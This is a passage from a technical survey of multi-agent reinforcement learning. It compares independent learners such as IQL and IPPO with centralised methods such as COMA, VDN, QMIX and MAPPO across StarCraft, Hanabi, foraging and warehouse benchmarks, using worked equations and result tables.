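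Some recent papers still use short memories. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) has each agent make a single yes-or-no choice in the design of an optical chip, and keeps the memory small to limit the bias from stale data. The paper also describes a bias that remains even when the data are fresh. Teammates explore during data collection but not during evaluation, so the stored rewards understate what an action earns with teammates at their best. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a memory of 5,000 entries for IQL in simple movement tasks, a fiftieth the size of Palmer and colleagues' memory.

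*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes IQL as the foundation of many of the best methods for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. These methods include the other two baselines in the paper's comparison. All of these use R2D2, a recurrent form of deep Q-learning that includes several later improvements.

### Q-learning without a replay memory

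Gallici and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, removed both the replay memory and the target network. Their method, PQN, runs many copies of the environment at once, trains on the experience they have just produced and then discards it. Because the copies are in different situations, they provide the variety that random batches from a memory would otherwise supply. For stability, PQN relies mainly on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that they cannot grow without limit. For one agent in a fixed environment, they prove that a wide enough network of this kind, with a small extra penalty on large weights, meets a condition for stable learning.

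On SMAX, a fast version of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), PQN ran 128 copies of the game for 128 steps each, trained on those 16,384 steps in four passes, and then collected new data. Its agents therefore never train on data from when their teammates followed much older policies. Gallici and colleagues emphasise a different advantage, that PQN needs less memory. A multi-agent replay buffer must hold every agent's observations, and in SMAX its size grows with the square of the number of agents. With 20 or more agents, it can fill a typical 10-gigabyte graphics card.

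Removing the replay memory did not reduce performance. In a single-agent test, adding a million-transition memory to PQN gave the same final performance but made training take about six times as long. On SMAX, the multi-agent version outperformed QMIX and MAPPO and learned even the hardest scenarios in about ten minutes, compared with an hour for QMIX. It also beat a version of VDN with a replay memory in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game.

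These multi-agent results are for PQN combined with VDN, a value decomposition method, so they don't measure how well independent learners would do without replay. IQL should gain at least as much from fresh data, because obsolete data harm it most, but Gallici and colleagues did not test this.

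## Benchmark papers of 2017 to 2019 in which independent learners lost

The StarCraft replay tests compared versions of IQL only with one another. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups compared deep independent learners with centralised methods, and the independent learners nearly always lost. Most of these groups were introducing a centralised method of their own.

### An early win for shared weights

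One of the first comparisons had the opposite result. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams with TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In one task, eight pursuers on a 16 by 16 grid hunted 30 randomly moving evaders and had to surround an evader on four sides to catch it.

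They organised the training in three ways. In the first, a central controller received every pursuer's observation and chose an action for each. It picked the eight actions separately, which cut its outputs from $5^8 = 390{,}625$ joint actions to 40. Under concurrent training, each pursuer had its own network. Under parameter sharing, all pursuers used one network, which received the pursuer's index as an extra input. With feed-forward networks, the central controller did worst.

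Gupta and colleagues chose parameter sharing for the rest of their experiments because it scaled best. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits them, along with Chu and Ye in the same year, with bringing the technique to deep multi-agent learning. Gupta and colleagues' shared policy learned from each agent's own observations, so it was an independent learner with parameter sharing. The method they compared it with controlled the team centrally during execution as well as training, so the experiment did not test CTDE.

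### Independent actor-critic, as first defined

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name "independent actor-critic" (IAC) for a baseline for its new method, COMA. It describes IAC as independent Q-learning with actor-critic in place of Q-learning. All agents share one actor and one critic. The input includes the agent's label, and a recurrent layer summarises its history. The paper calls the learning independent because the critic estimates the value of each agent's own action, not of the joint action.

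They tested two variants. IAC-V is the form described earlier, in which the critic estimates $V(h_i)$ and the actor learns from the error $r + \gamma V(h_i') - V(h_i)$. In IAC-Q, the critic estimates a value for each of the agent's actions. The actor then uses the advantage, which measures how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average action:

$$A(h_i,a_i) = Q(h_i,a_i) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid h_i)\,Q(h_i,b)$$

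If attacking is worth 6, retreating is worth 2 and the agent does each half the time, the average value is 4 and the advantage of attacking is $6 - 4 = 2$. Subtracting the average makes individual gradient estimates less noisy without changing their mean.

### COMA's counterfactual term

COMA keeps the same actors but replaces the local critic with a centralised one, $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, which receives the full state and the joint action. Its advantage for agent $i$ is

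$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\,Q\bigl(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, b)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over the actions agent $i$ could have taken, with the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ held fixed. The result estimates how much agent $i$'s choice contributed, given what its teammates did.

Suppose an agent attacks or retreats with equal probability, and attacking adds 4 to the team's return. Its teammate usually adds 6 but this time explores and adds nothing. An IAC-V critic predicts about $2 + 6 = 8$. The team gets 4, so the error is −4, and the agent becomes less likely to attack even though attacking was the better action. Given the same teammate action, COMA's critic estimates 4 for attacking and 0 for retreating, which average to 2 under the agent's policy, so the advantage of attacking is $4 - 2 = +2$. Over many battles, IAC's errors cancel out because the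 teammate explores just as often when the agent retreats, but they still make the gradient noisy, especially when many teammates are exploring.

A centralised critic that estimates only $V(s)$ has much the same problem, because it ignores the teammates' current actions. Foerster and colleagues also tested two intermediate versions to separate the effects of the centralised critic and the counterfactual term. Central-V learns $V(s)$ and estimates the advantage from its temporal-difference error, while Central-QV learns both $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ and $V(s)$ and uses their difference.

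### COMA against IAC in StarCraft

The tests were four StarCraft battles between equal teams: three marines (3m), five marines (5m), five wraiths (5w), and two dragoons with three zealots (2d_3z). Foerster and colleagues limited each unit's field of view to its firing range, which also disabled a built-in command that walks a unit into range before it fires. A hand-written rule that concentrates fire on one enemy at a time won 98% of 5m battles with a full view but only 66% with the restricted view.

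They trained each method 35 times. The table gives mean win percentages over the last 1,000 test battles.

| Method | 3m | 5m | 5w | 2d_3z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAC-V | 47 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
| IAC-Q | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
| Central-V | 83 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Central-QV | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |

COMA beat both versions of IAC on every map, but the benefit of a centralised critic alone varied widely. On 3m, central-V's win rate was 27 percentage points higher than that of the better IAC variant. On 5m it was only 4 points higher (67 ± 5 against 63 ± 2), and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so most of COMA's lead there came from the counterfactual term. On 2d_3z, no learning method matched the win rate of the hand-written rule, and the interval for IAC-Q was ±21.

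The critics differed in architecture as well as in the information they received. The IAC critics shared every layer but the last with the actor, whereas the centralised critic was a separate feed-forward network. Foerster and colleagues expected the shared layers to speed up learning, so they took IAC's slower progress as further evidence for the centralised critic. But sharing can also hurt, because the critic's updates change the features that the actor relies on. The experiment did not include a separate critic restricted to the agent's own history, which would have distinguished the effect of sharing layers from the effect of the critic's information.

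Foerster and colleagues tuned the settings coarsely on 5m and reused them on the other three maps. The most sensitive setting was $\lambda$, which determines how much the critic's targets rely on longer stretches of actual reward. A value of 0.8 worked best for both COMA and the baselines, so the baselines got some tuning. IAC's scores were closest to central-V's on 5m, the map used for tuning.

### MADDPG and the silent speaker

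Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, developed a similar idea at the same time. Their method, MADDPG, gives each agent its own centralised critic, so agents can have different or even opposing rewards. The actor $\mu_i$ outputs one continuous action, such as a direction and force of movement, and learns from the slope of the critic:

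$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\nabla_{\psi_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\dots,a_n)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ can contain all the agents' observations. The slope $\nabla_{a_i} Q_i$ gives the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the value, and the other factor converts that into a change in the actor's weights. If the critic receives only $o_i$ and $a_i$, each agent independently runs DDPG, a single-agent algorithm. Lowe and colleagues argue that once a critic receives all the agents' actions, the transition probabilities it has to learn no longer depend on the teammates' policies.

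In their clearest test, a speaker knows the colour of the target landmark but cannot move. A listener can move but does not know which of three landmarks is the target. After 25,000 episodes, the MADDPG listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes. The independent methods did far worse:

| Method | Target reached |
|---|---|
| MADDPG | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 32.0% |
| Deep Q-learning | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 20.6% |
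| Actor-critic | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method | 13.6% |

The independent listeners learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks, which looks like relative overgeneralisation. While the speaker's messages are still random, the middle is a fairly good place to be whatever the target, and a listener that stays there gives the speaker no reason to send useful messages. Lowe and colleagues point out that a speaker who sends the right message is penalised when the listener goes the wrong way.

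The gap was much smaller in a task without communication, where agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG had an average distance to a landmark of 1.767 and 0.209 collisions per episode, compared with 1.858 and 0.375 for DDPG. With six agents, the distances were 3.345 for MADDPG and 3.350 for DDPG. These agents could observe one another's positions, as Tan's more successful hunters could.

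Lowe and colleagues also argue that independent policy gradients become much less informative as teams grow. In their example, $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the team earns 1 only if all choose 1. The gradient estimate from one round points in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, which is 1 in 8 for three agents and 1 in 1,024 for ten. In every other round the reward is zero, so the estimate is zero and the agents learn nothing. But a centralised critic has to learn from the same rare successes, so the example shows the difficulty of joint exploration at least as much as a weakness of independent learning.

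All the methods used the same learning rate, and all but TRPO used the same batch size. The replay memory held a million transitions, which probably hurt the independent methods that used it. Lowe and colleagues trained each method ten times on the speaker-and-listener task and three times on the landmark-covering task.

### VDN and rewards earned by somebody else

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, compared IQL with two kinds of centralised learning. One was a controller that chose joint actions, and the other was their own method, VDN. VDN's team value is a sum,

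$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

and training reduces the squared gap between this sum and its target:

$$\Bigl(r + \gamma \sum_{i} \max_b Q_i(h_i',b) - \sum_{i} Q_i(h_i,a_i)\Bigr)^2$$

The networks are almost the same as IQL's, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out.

Sunehag and colleagues argue that IQL suffers from spurious rewards, which an agent receives for what a teammate does out of its sight. In their Fetch game, two agents with a very small field of view carry items across a maze. The team earns 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Suppose that when one agent picks up an item, there is a 50% chance that its unseen teammate is making a delivery, and the same chance when it does nothing. With IQL, the first agent learns from rewards of 3 or 8 for the same pick-up and 0 or 5 for doing nothing.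 The averages, 5.5 and 2.5, still rank the actions correctly, but the rewards are very noisy. VDN can attribute the 5 to the teammate, whose observations predict the delivery. In a trained team, each agent's value rose mainly before its own pick-ups and deliveries.

The central controller had a different problem, which Sunehag and colleagues call the "lazy agent". Once one agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team reward, so the controller learns to keep the second agent idle.

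"Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" (VDN; Sunehag et al., 2017) compared nine architectures on seven two-player tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each. Three tasks were versions of Fetch. Three others were versions of Switch, in which the agents started at opposite ends of a map and had to cross to the other end. Two of the Switch maps had narrow corridors where the agents could block each other. In the last task, Checkers, an agent that earned 10 per apple needed its partner, which earned only 1, to clear a path through the lemons and leave the apples alone. Every version of VDN that kept the agents separate did much better than independent Q-learning and the joint-action controller.

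The independent learners had separate weights, while the best versions of VDN shared weights and sometimes exchanged information between agents. But VDN also clearly beat them without these additions. Sunehag and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture made no dramatic difference. They also report that independent learners did worse with a lower setting for how far rewards propagate back in time, so the setting they chose suited IQL. VDN's win is therefore some of the best evidence against IQL from these years, although all the tasks had only two agents and tiny fields of view.

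### QMIX and the two-step game

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced VDN's sum with a learned function:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s\bigl(Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,Q_n(h_n,a_n)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \text{ for every agent } i$$

The function $f_s$ is a small mixing network. Other networks generate its weights from the full state and make them non-negative, which guarantees the inequality. The state is needed only during training.

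Rashid and colleagues compared IQL, VDN and QMIX on a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses which of two payoff tables the agents will play. In the first table, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the second, the reward is 0 if both agents play A, 1 if their actions differ, and 8 if both play B. IQL and VDN ended with a reward of 7, and QMIX with 8.

IQL failed because the agents acted at random throughout training. In the second table, an agent that plays B against a random partner earns $(1+8)/2 = 4.5$ on average. IQL's learned values were 4.50 and 4.47, below the guaranteed 7. VDN failed because the sum of per-agent values that best fits the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8 gives 6.5 for the best joint action, which is also below 7.

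Rashid and colleagues chose permanent random play to isolate what each method can represent. The game does test that, but it is a poor test of IQL as people normally use it. If both agents preferred B and explored at a rate of $\epsilon$, B would be worth $8 - 3.5\epsilon$ to each, which is more than 7 once $\epsilon$ falls below about 0.29. IQL would therefore probably find the better table under an ordinary schedule with declining exploration. QMIX can't represent games, such as the climbing game, in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment.

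The main experiment used six StarCraft II battles with three to nine units per side and 20 runs per method. IQL did not learn to win consistently on any map, and VDN beat it on all six. QMIX did best, with its largest lead on the two biggest maps with mixed unit types. IQL and VDN both improved quickly at first by attacking the first visible enemy, but their win rates dropped sharply when they also explored moving around. VDN learned to combine small movements with firing, but IQL did not recover.

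IQL's replay memory may explain part of this failure. All the methods stored the last 5,000 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. If a battle lasts 50 steps, that phase lasts 1,000 episodes, and each stays in memory until the agents have played 5,000 more. The network's listed inputs included no fingerprint to mark old data. Rashid and colleagues nonetheless called IQL a "surprisingly strong benchmark" in practice, even in competitive games.

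### The original SMAC results

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, turned StarCraft battles into a standard benchmark, SMAC, with 14 scenarios against a stronger built-in opponent. They also released code that includes IQL and VDN as baselines. In all the Q-learning methods, the agents shared a recurrent network that took each agent's label as an extra input.

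The table gives each method's median win percentage over five runs. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the difficulty groups based on how well the algorithms performed.

| Map | Group | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | Easy | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 2s3z | Easy | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 |
| 3s5z | Easy | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 |
| 1c3s5z | Easy | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 |
| 10m_vs_11m | Easy | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 |
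| 2c_vs_64zg | Hard | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 |
| bane_vs_bane | Hard | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 |
| 5m_vs_6m | Hard | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 3s_vs_5z | Hard | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 27m_vs_30m | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| MMM2 | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| corridor | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

IQL solved two maps. On 2s_vs_1sc, where two units attack one stationary defence, every method nearly always won. On bane_vs_bane, which has 24 units a side, IQL easily found a winning strategy, while the other methods struggled and their results varied widely between runs. In later tests in *MA2QL* (2022), IQL also won every battle on 3s_vs_4z, a map not in this table.

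Averaged over the 14 maps, the win rates were 31% for IQL, 53% for VDN and 65% for QMIX. The largest gaps between IQL and VDN were on 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 10m_vs_11m, at 63 to 74 percentage points. On the five super-hard maps, VDN did almost as badly as IQL, so adding up the agents' values was not enough. Only QMIX made real progress on any of these maps, and it did so on two.

Each figure is the best median from about 25 tests, run every 10,000 steps over the last 250,000 training steps. Taking the best result favors methods whose performance fluctuates, as IQL's often does, so this choice probably did not cause IQL's poor results.

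IQL did better than COMA on eight maps and worse on one, and both scored zero on the other five. A centralised critic therefore did not guarantee better results than an independent learner, even in a benchmark that COMA's own developers helped to build. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the gap to Q-learning's ability to reuse old experience, whereas COMA discards its data after each update. The two methods differ in too many ways for this to be a clean test of centralisation, and SMAC's first results did not include IAC, COMA's closest independent counterpart. COMA also did poorly on every task in SMAC and its successor, SMACv2, in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

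### Independent learners that copied their own successes

One paper from 2019 had independent learners beating COMA. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, had each agent keep a small store of its highest-earning episodes and of the best stretches within them. Each agent also trains a classifier $D$, which estimates how likely a given observation and action are to come from that store and not from its ordinary experience. The agent then learns from an adjusted reward:

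$$r' = r + \lambda\,\bigl[\log D - \log(1-D)\bigr]$$

In IGASIL, the bracket is about +1.4 when $D$ is 0.8 and about −1.4 when $D$ is 0.2, so the agents tend to repeat what worked. Because they receive the same team reward, they store the same episodes at the same time and imitate the same joint successes without communicating.

Hao and colleagues tested it on two of COMA's four StarCraft maps:

| Method | 5m | 2d_3z |
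|---|---|---|
| IAC | 45 | 23 |
| IAC that imitates whole successful episodes | 85 | 76 |
| COMA | 81 | 47 |
| IGASIL | 96 | 87 |

The COMA figures come from the original COMA paper, not a new run. The newer paper's agents used feed-forward networks and reused old experience, and units of the same type shared weights. With five runs per method and a setup that only resembled COMA's, this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. But the gap on 2d_3z is 40 points, and the simpler imitation method also beat COMA on both maps.

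Hao and colleagues ran a centralised method, MADDPG, in their second task, a pursuit game with payoffs almost identical to the climbing game's. Two rescuers choose which of three animals to catch and do best if they choose the same one. Both MADDPG and independent DDPG settled on the animal worth 5, while IGASIL found the one worth 11. MADDPG's centralised critics did not prevent relative overgeneralisation. Like optimistic Q-learning, IGASIL learns most from its best outcomes, so in noisy games it might learn to repeat lucky episodes. Hao and colleagues tested it only with deterministic rewards.

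### How much the baseline's implementation mattered

Two of these papers measured IAC on 5m. Foerster and colleagues reported 63% for one variant and 58% for the other, while Hao and colleagues reported 45%. The two papers used the same battle and probably a similar field of view, but the network, the training data and much of the code differed. These differences lowered IAC's score by at least 13 points, more than the 4 points IAC-V gained from a centralised critic in the COMA experiment.

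The settings behind the SMAC scores also changed. An early release trained the networks once every eight episodes, while the published version trained them after every episode. Samvelyan and colleagues searched over network designs and loss weights for one method, QTRAN, a more flexible form of value decomposition, and chose the version that did best on three test maps. For IQL, they list the same learning rate, memory size and exploration schedule as for QMIX. This keeps the comparison consistent, but settings that suit QMIX may not suit an independent learner.

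The proposed method usually won these comparisons under its authors' settings, but they left open how well an independent learner would do if tuned with as much effort. That question became more pressing when later tuning also raised QMIX's scores, and when researchers tested IPPO, a close relative of the IAC that COMA had beaten, on the same StarCraft benchmark.

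## Re-tests of 2020 to 2026 in which independent learners often matched centralised methods

COMA beat a simple version of independent actor-critic. In 2020 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained independent learners with a newer algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and found that they beat QMIX on three of SMAC's hardest maps. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, then improved the centralised version of PPO, tuned both versions, and found little difference between them on most StarCraft maps. Other groups ran wider comparisons on foraging games, simulated warehouses, arcade games and traffic signals, where independent learners often matched centralised methods. When they did clearly worse, the agents usually lacked information that a teammate had, or the team was large.

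### How IPPO learns

IPPO keeps IAC's two networks, an actor and a critic that receive only the agent's own recent observations, but trains them differently. In Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' version, eight copies of the game run in parallel for 64 or 128 steps. The algorithm then trains the shared networks on that batch for one or four passes, depending on the map, and discards it. With six agents and 128 steps, a batch holds $8 \times 128 \times 6 = 6{,}144$ samples.

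As in IAC, the critic's error at step $t$ is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$, where $r_t$ is the team reward. IPPO adds up the errors of the following steps as well, with shrinking weights, to get the advantage of the action taken at step $t$:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{H} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $H$ is the number of later steps included. With $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate error counts, so the estimate depends heavily on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum becomes the reward the team collected, plus the critic's estimate for the end of the batch, minus the critic's estimate at the start. This estimate is less biased but noisier. IPPO uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so each later step counts about 6% less than the one before. If the errors at three successive steps are 1, 0 and 2, the first action has an advantage of about $1 + 0 + 0.94^2 \times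 2 = 2.8$.

The actor makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but only up to a limit. Let $\rho$ be the action's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability when the agent took it. The actor maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\bigr)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose the agent attacked with probability 0.5 and the advantage was 2. Raising the probability to 0.6 brings $\rho$ to 1.2 and the objective to 2.4. Beyond 0.6 the objective stays at 2.4, so this sample no longer pushes the policy. If the advantage was −2 and other samples have meanwhile pushed the probability up to 0.7, the smaller term is the unclipped −2.8, and the sample still pushes the probability back down.

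The limit applies to each agent separately, so the team's behaviour can still change a good deal in one update. If six agents each raise the probability of their part of a joint action by 20%, the joint action becomes about three times as likely ($1.2^6 \approx 3$).

IPPO also clips the critic's updates. With $\hat R$ for the return the critic should predict and $V_{\text{old}}$ for its estimate before the update, the usual form of the loss is

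$$\max\Bigl[(V-\hat R)^2,\;\; \bigl(V_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{clip}(V - V_{\text{old}}, -\epsilon, \epsilon) - \hat R\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

If the old estimate was 10 and the target is 12, the second term stops falling once the new estimate passes 10.2. It is then the larger term, so moving the estimate further on this batch does not reduce the loss. Yu and colleagues use this form, which takes the larger of the two terms. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues print the smaller instead. As printed, their formula would let the estimate move all the way to 12, which contradicts their own description, so it may be a slip in the write-up. The training objective also includes a small entropy bonus, which keeps the policy random enough to continue exploring.

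### IPPO on the StarCraft maps

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 SMAC maps against the hardest built-in opponent. IPPO did better than IQL and was generally more stable. It beat QMIX on corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and two easy maps. They also compared IPPO with MAPPO, a PPO method with a centralised critic. The table gives median win percentages after 10 million steps.

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO |
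|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 |

The MAPPO column comes from an anonymous paper written at the same time, so the two columns differ in code and tuning as well as in the critic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested a version of IPPO in which they changed only the critic, giving it the full state. That version also did substantially worse than the original IPPO on a selection of hard maps.

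Schroeder de Witt and colleagues varied IPPO's settings by map, including the number of past observations the network received, its size and the number of training passes. This tuning does not explain IPPO's wins on the three hardest maps in the table, although it looks like an unfair advantage. The settings were identical on those three maps except for the size of the mini-batches, which was always half the full batch. The comparison lacked a centralised critic tuned as carefully as IPPO.

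### MAPPO with a tuned critic

MAPPO differs from IPPO only in the critic's input. Like central-V in the COMA experiments, MAPPO's critic estimates the value of a state, not of a joint action, so an agent cannot use it directly to separate its own contribution from a teammate's.

Yu and colleagues found that the choice of "whole game" input mattered a great deal. They compared four on SMAC:

- All the agents' observations joined end to end. This input grows with the team and did badly, particularly on maps with many agents.
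- The state that the game itself provides. It leaves out details specific to one agent, such as its identity and the actions open to it, and gave weaker results on the harder maps.
- The game's state joined to the agent's own observation, which did well.
- The same input with the duplicated features removed, which did better still on a few maps.

A critic that receives the game's state instead of the agent's own observation gains some information but loses other information, which probably explains part of MAPPO's poor results in 2020.

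To keep the comparison fair, Yu and colleagues searched equally large sets of settings for the PPO methods and for their own implementations of QMIX and MADDPG. They tested on 23 SMAC maps, with six runs per map of up to 10 million steps, and scored each run by its median win rate over the last ten tests. The table shows six of the harder maps, and its MAPPO results use the pruned input.

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
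|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| MMM2 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| corridor | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

MAPPO went from 0% to 100% on corridor and from 9% to 88% on 6h_vs_8z, so it lost in 2020 mostly because of its implementation. IPPO also improved on both maps. It came within 4 percentage points of MAPPO on 22 of the 23 maps, though its median was never higher. On the remaining map, 27m_vs_30m, which has the largest team, IPPO trailed by 24 points.

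The choice of critic input could matter as much as the choice between MAPPO and IPPO. With duplicated features left in the critic input, MAPPO's win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z fell to 63.3%, 19.5 points below IPPO's. Results on that map varied widely between runs, so a gap of this size calls for some caution.

Yu and colleagues remark that the IPPO results of 2020 were still worse overall than those of QMIX, the method that had made independent learners look weak. Their own tuned IPPO had a higher median than their QMIX on 19 maps and a lower one on only two, 10m_vs_11m and MMM2.

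### Football, Hanabi and the speaker again

Yu and colleagues trained PPO teams on short attacking drills in Google Research Football, where each agent's observation already contains the full state. This makes IPPO and MAPPO the same algorithm, so the results, though reported under MAPPO's name, are in effect those of an independent learner with shared weights. The teams scored in 77% of hard counterattacks, compared with 3% for QMIX, and beat QMIX by 49 to 87 percentage points across the six drills.

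Hanabi gave the opposite result. During training, MAPPO's critic receives the player's own cards, which the player can't see. The table shows average scores out of 25. It pairs VDN with SAD, a form of Q-learning in which agents also receive the actions their teammates considered best.

| Players | IPPO | MAPPO | SAD | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 | 23.87 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 | 23.69 | 23.71 |
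| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 | 23.27 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 | 22.06 | 21.28 |

The centralised critic did not improve the score with two players, but with five it added 2.3 points, and IPPO also scored below VDN. Yu and colleagues took the SAD and VDN scores from an earlier paper but ran IPPO and MAPPO themselves.

They also re-tested the particle tasks from the MADDPG paper, including the speaker-listener task. IPPO did about as well as the centralised methods or better, and finished only slightly below MAPPO on the two tasks that require communication. The independent listeners' failure in 2017 was therefore due in good part to the algorithms and settings of the time.

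### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* compares nine existing algorithms on 25 tasks. It proposes no method of its own, which removes one common reason to doubt such comparisons. Its codebase, EPyMARL, extends the software behind the original SMAC results. The three independent learners are IQL, IPPO and IA2C, a modern version of IAC that collects experience from several copies of the game at once. The six centralised methods are MAPPO, COMA, MADDPG, VDN, QMIX and MAA2C, which is IA2C with a centralised critic.

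The researchers tuned every algorithm the same way, by searching a grid of settings on one task per environment, with three runs per combination, and using the best combination on that environment's other tasks. The final results average five runs. Methods that cannot reuse old data, including IPPO and MAPPO, trained on ten times as many steps as the Q-learning methods. The researchers justified this because simulated steps take little compute, but it makes results harder to compare between the two families. Comparisons within a family, such as IPPO against MAPPO or IQL against VDN, don't have this problem.

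The table shows the highest average return each method reached during training on a selection of tasks. Higher is better, including for negative scores.

| Task | IQL | IA2C | IPPO | MAA2C | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −18.4 | −12.6 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −10.7 | −16.0 | −11.6 |
| SMAC, 3s5z | 16.4 | 18.6 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| SMAC, MMM2 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
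| SMAC, corridor | 15.7 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 17.1 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| SMAC, 3s_vs_5z | 21.2 | 4.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, 5 foods | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 0.3 | 8.2 | 20.2 | 8.4 | 21.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 0.7 | 26.3 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 49.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 0.1 | 6.5 | 19.8 | 10.3 | 27.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

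An independent learner had the highest return on two of the five StarCraft maps, IA2C on corridor and IQL on 3s_vs_5z. On MMM2 all three independent learners were well behind the best centralised methods. IPPO did worst relative to MAPPO on 3s5z, where it was clearly inferior, although that map was used for tuning. In Yu and colleagues' tests, however, IPPO and MAPPO both won 96.9% of battles on 3s5z. This disagreement between the two groups is larger than most of the differences between algorithms that either group reported.

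In the foraging games, agents and food items have levels, and a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's. Most items are easy to collect by walking up to them, so an agent can do fairly well without attending much to the others. IQL did well on the smaller grids. It failed on the three largest, but so did VDN and QMIX, while IA2C did about as well as MAA2C. Results differed mainly between Q-learning and actor-critic methods, and centralisation made little difference within either family. The tenfold difference in training steps between the two families may explain part of this gap.

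The warehouse tasks have sparse rewards because the team earns nothing until a robot has found a requested shelf, picked it up and carried it to a workstation. Each robot sees only a 3 by 3 patch of the floor. IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA and MADDPG learned almost nothing. IPPO learned well, and with two robots its results did not differ significantly from MAPPO's. With four robots the centralised critic helped, which *Benchmarking* attributes to the narrow aisles, where four robots often block one another and two rarely do. IPPO still scored far above every value decomposition method.

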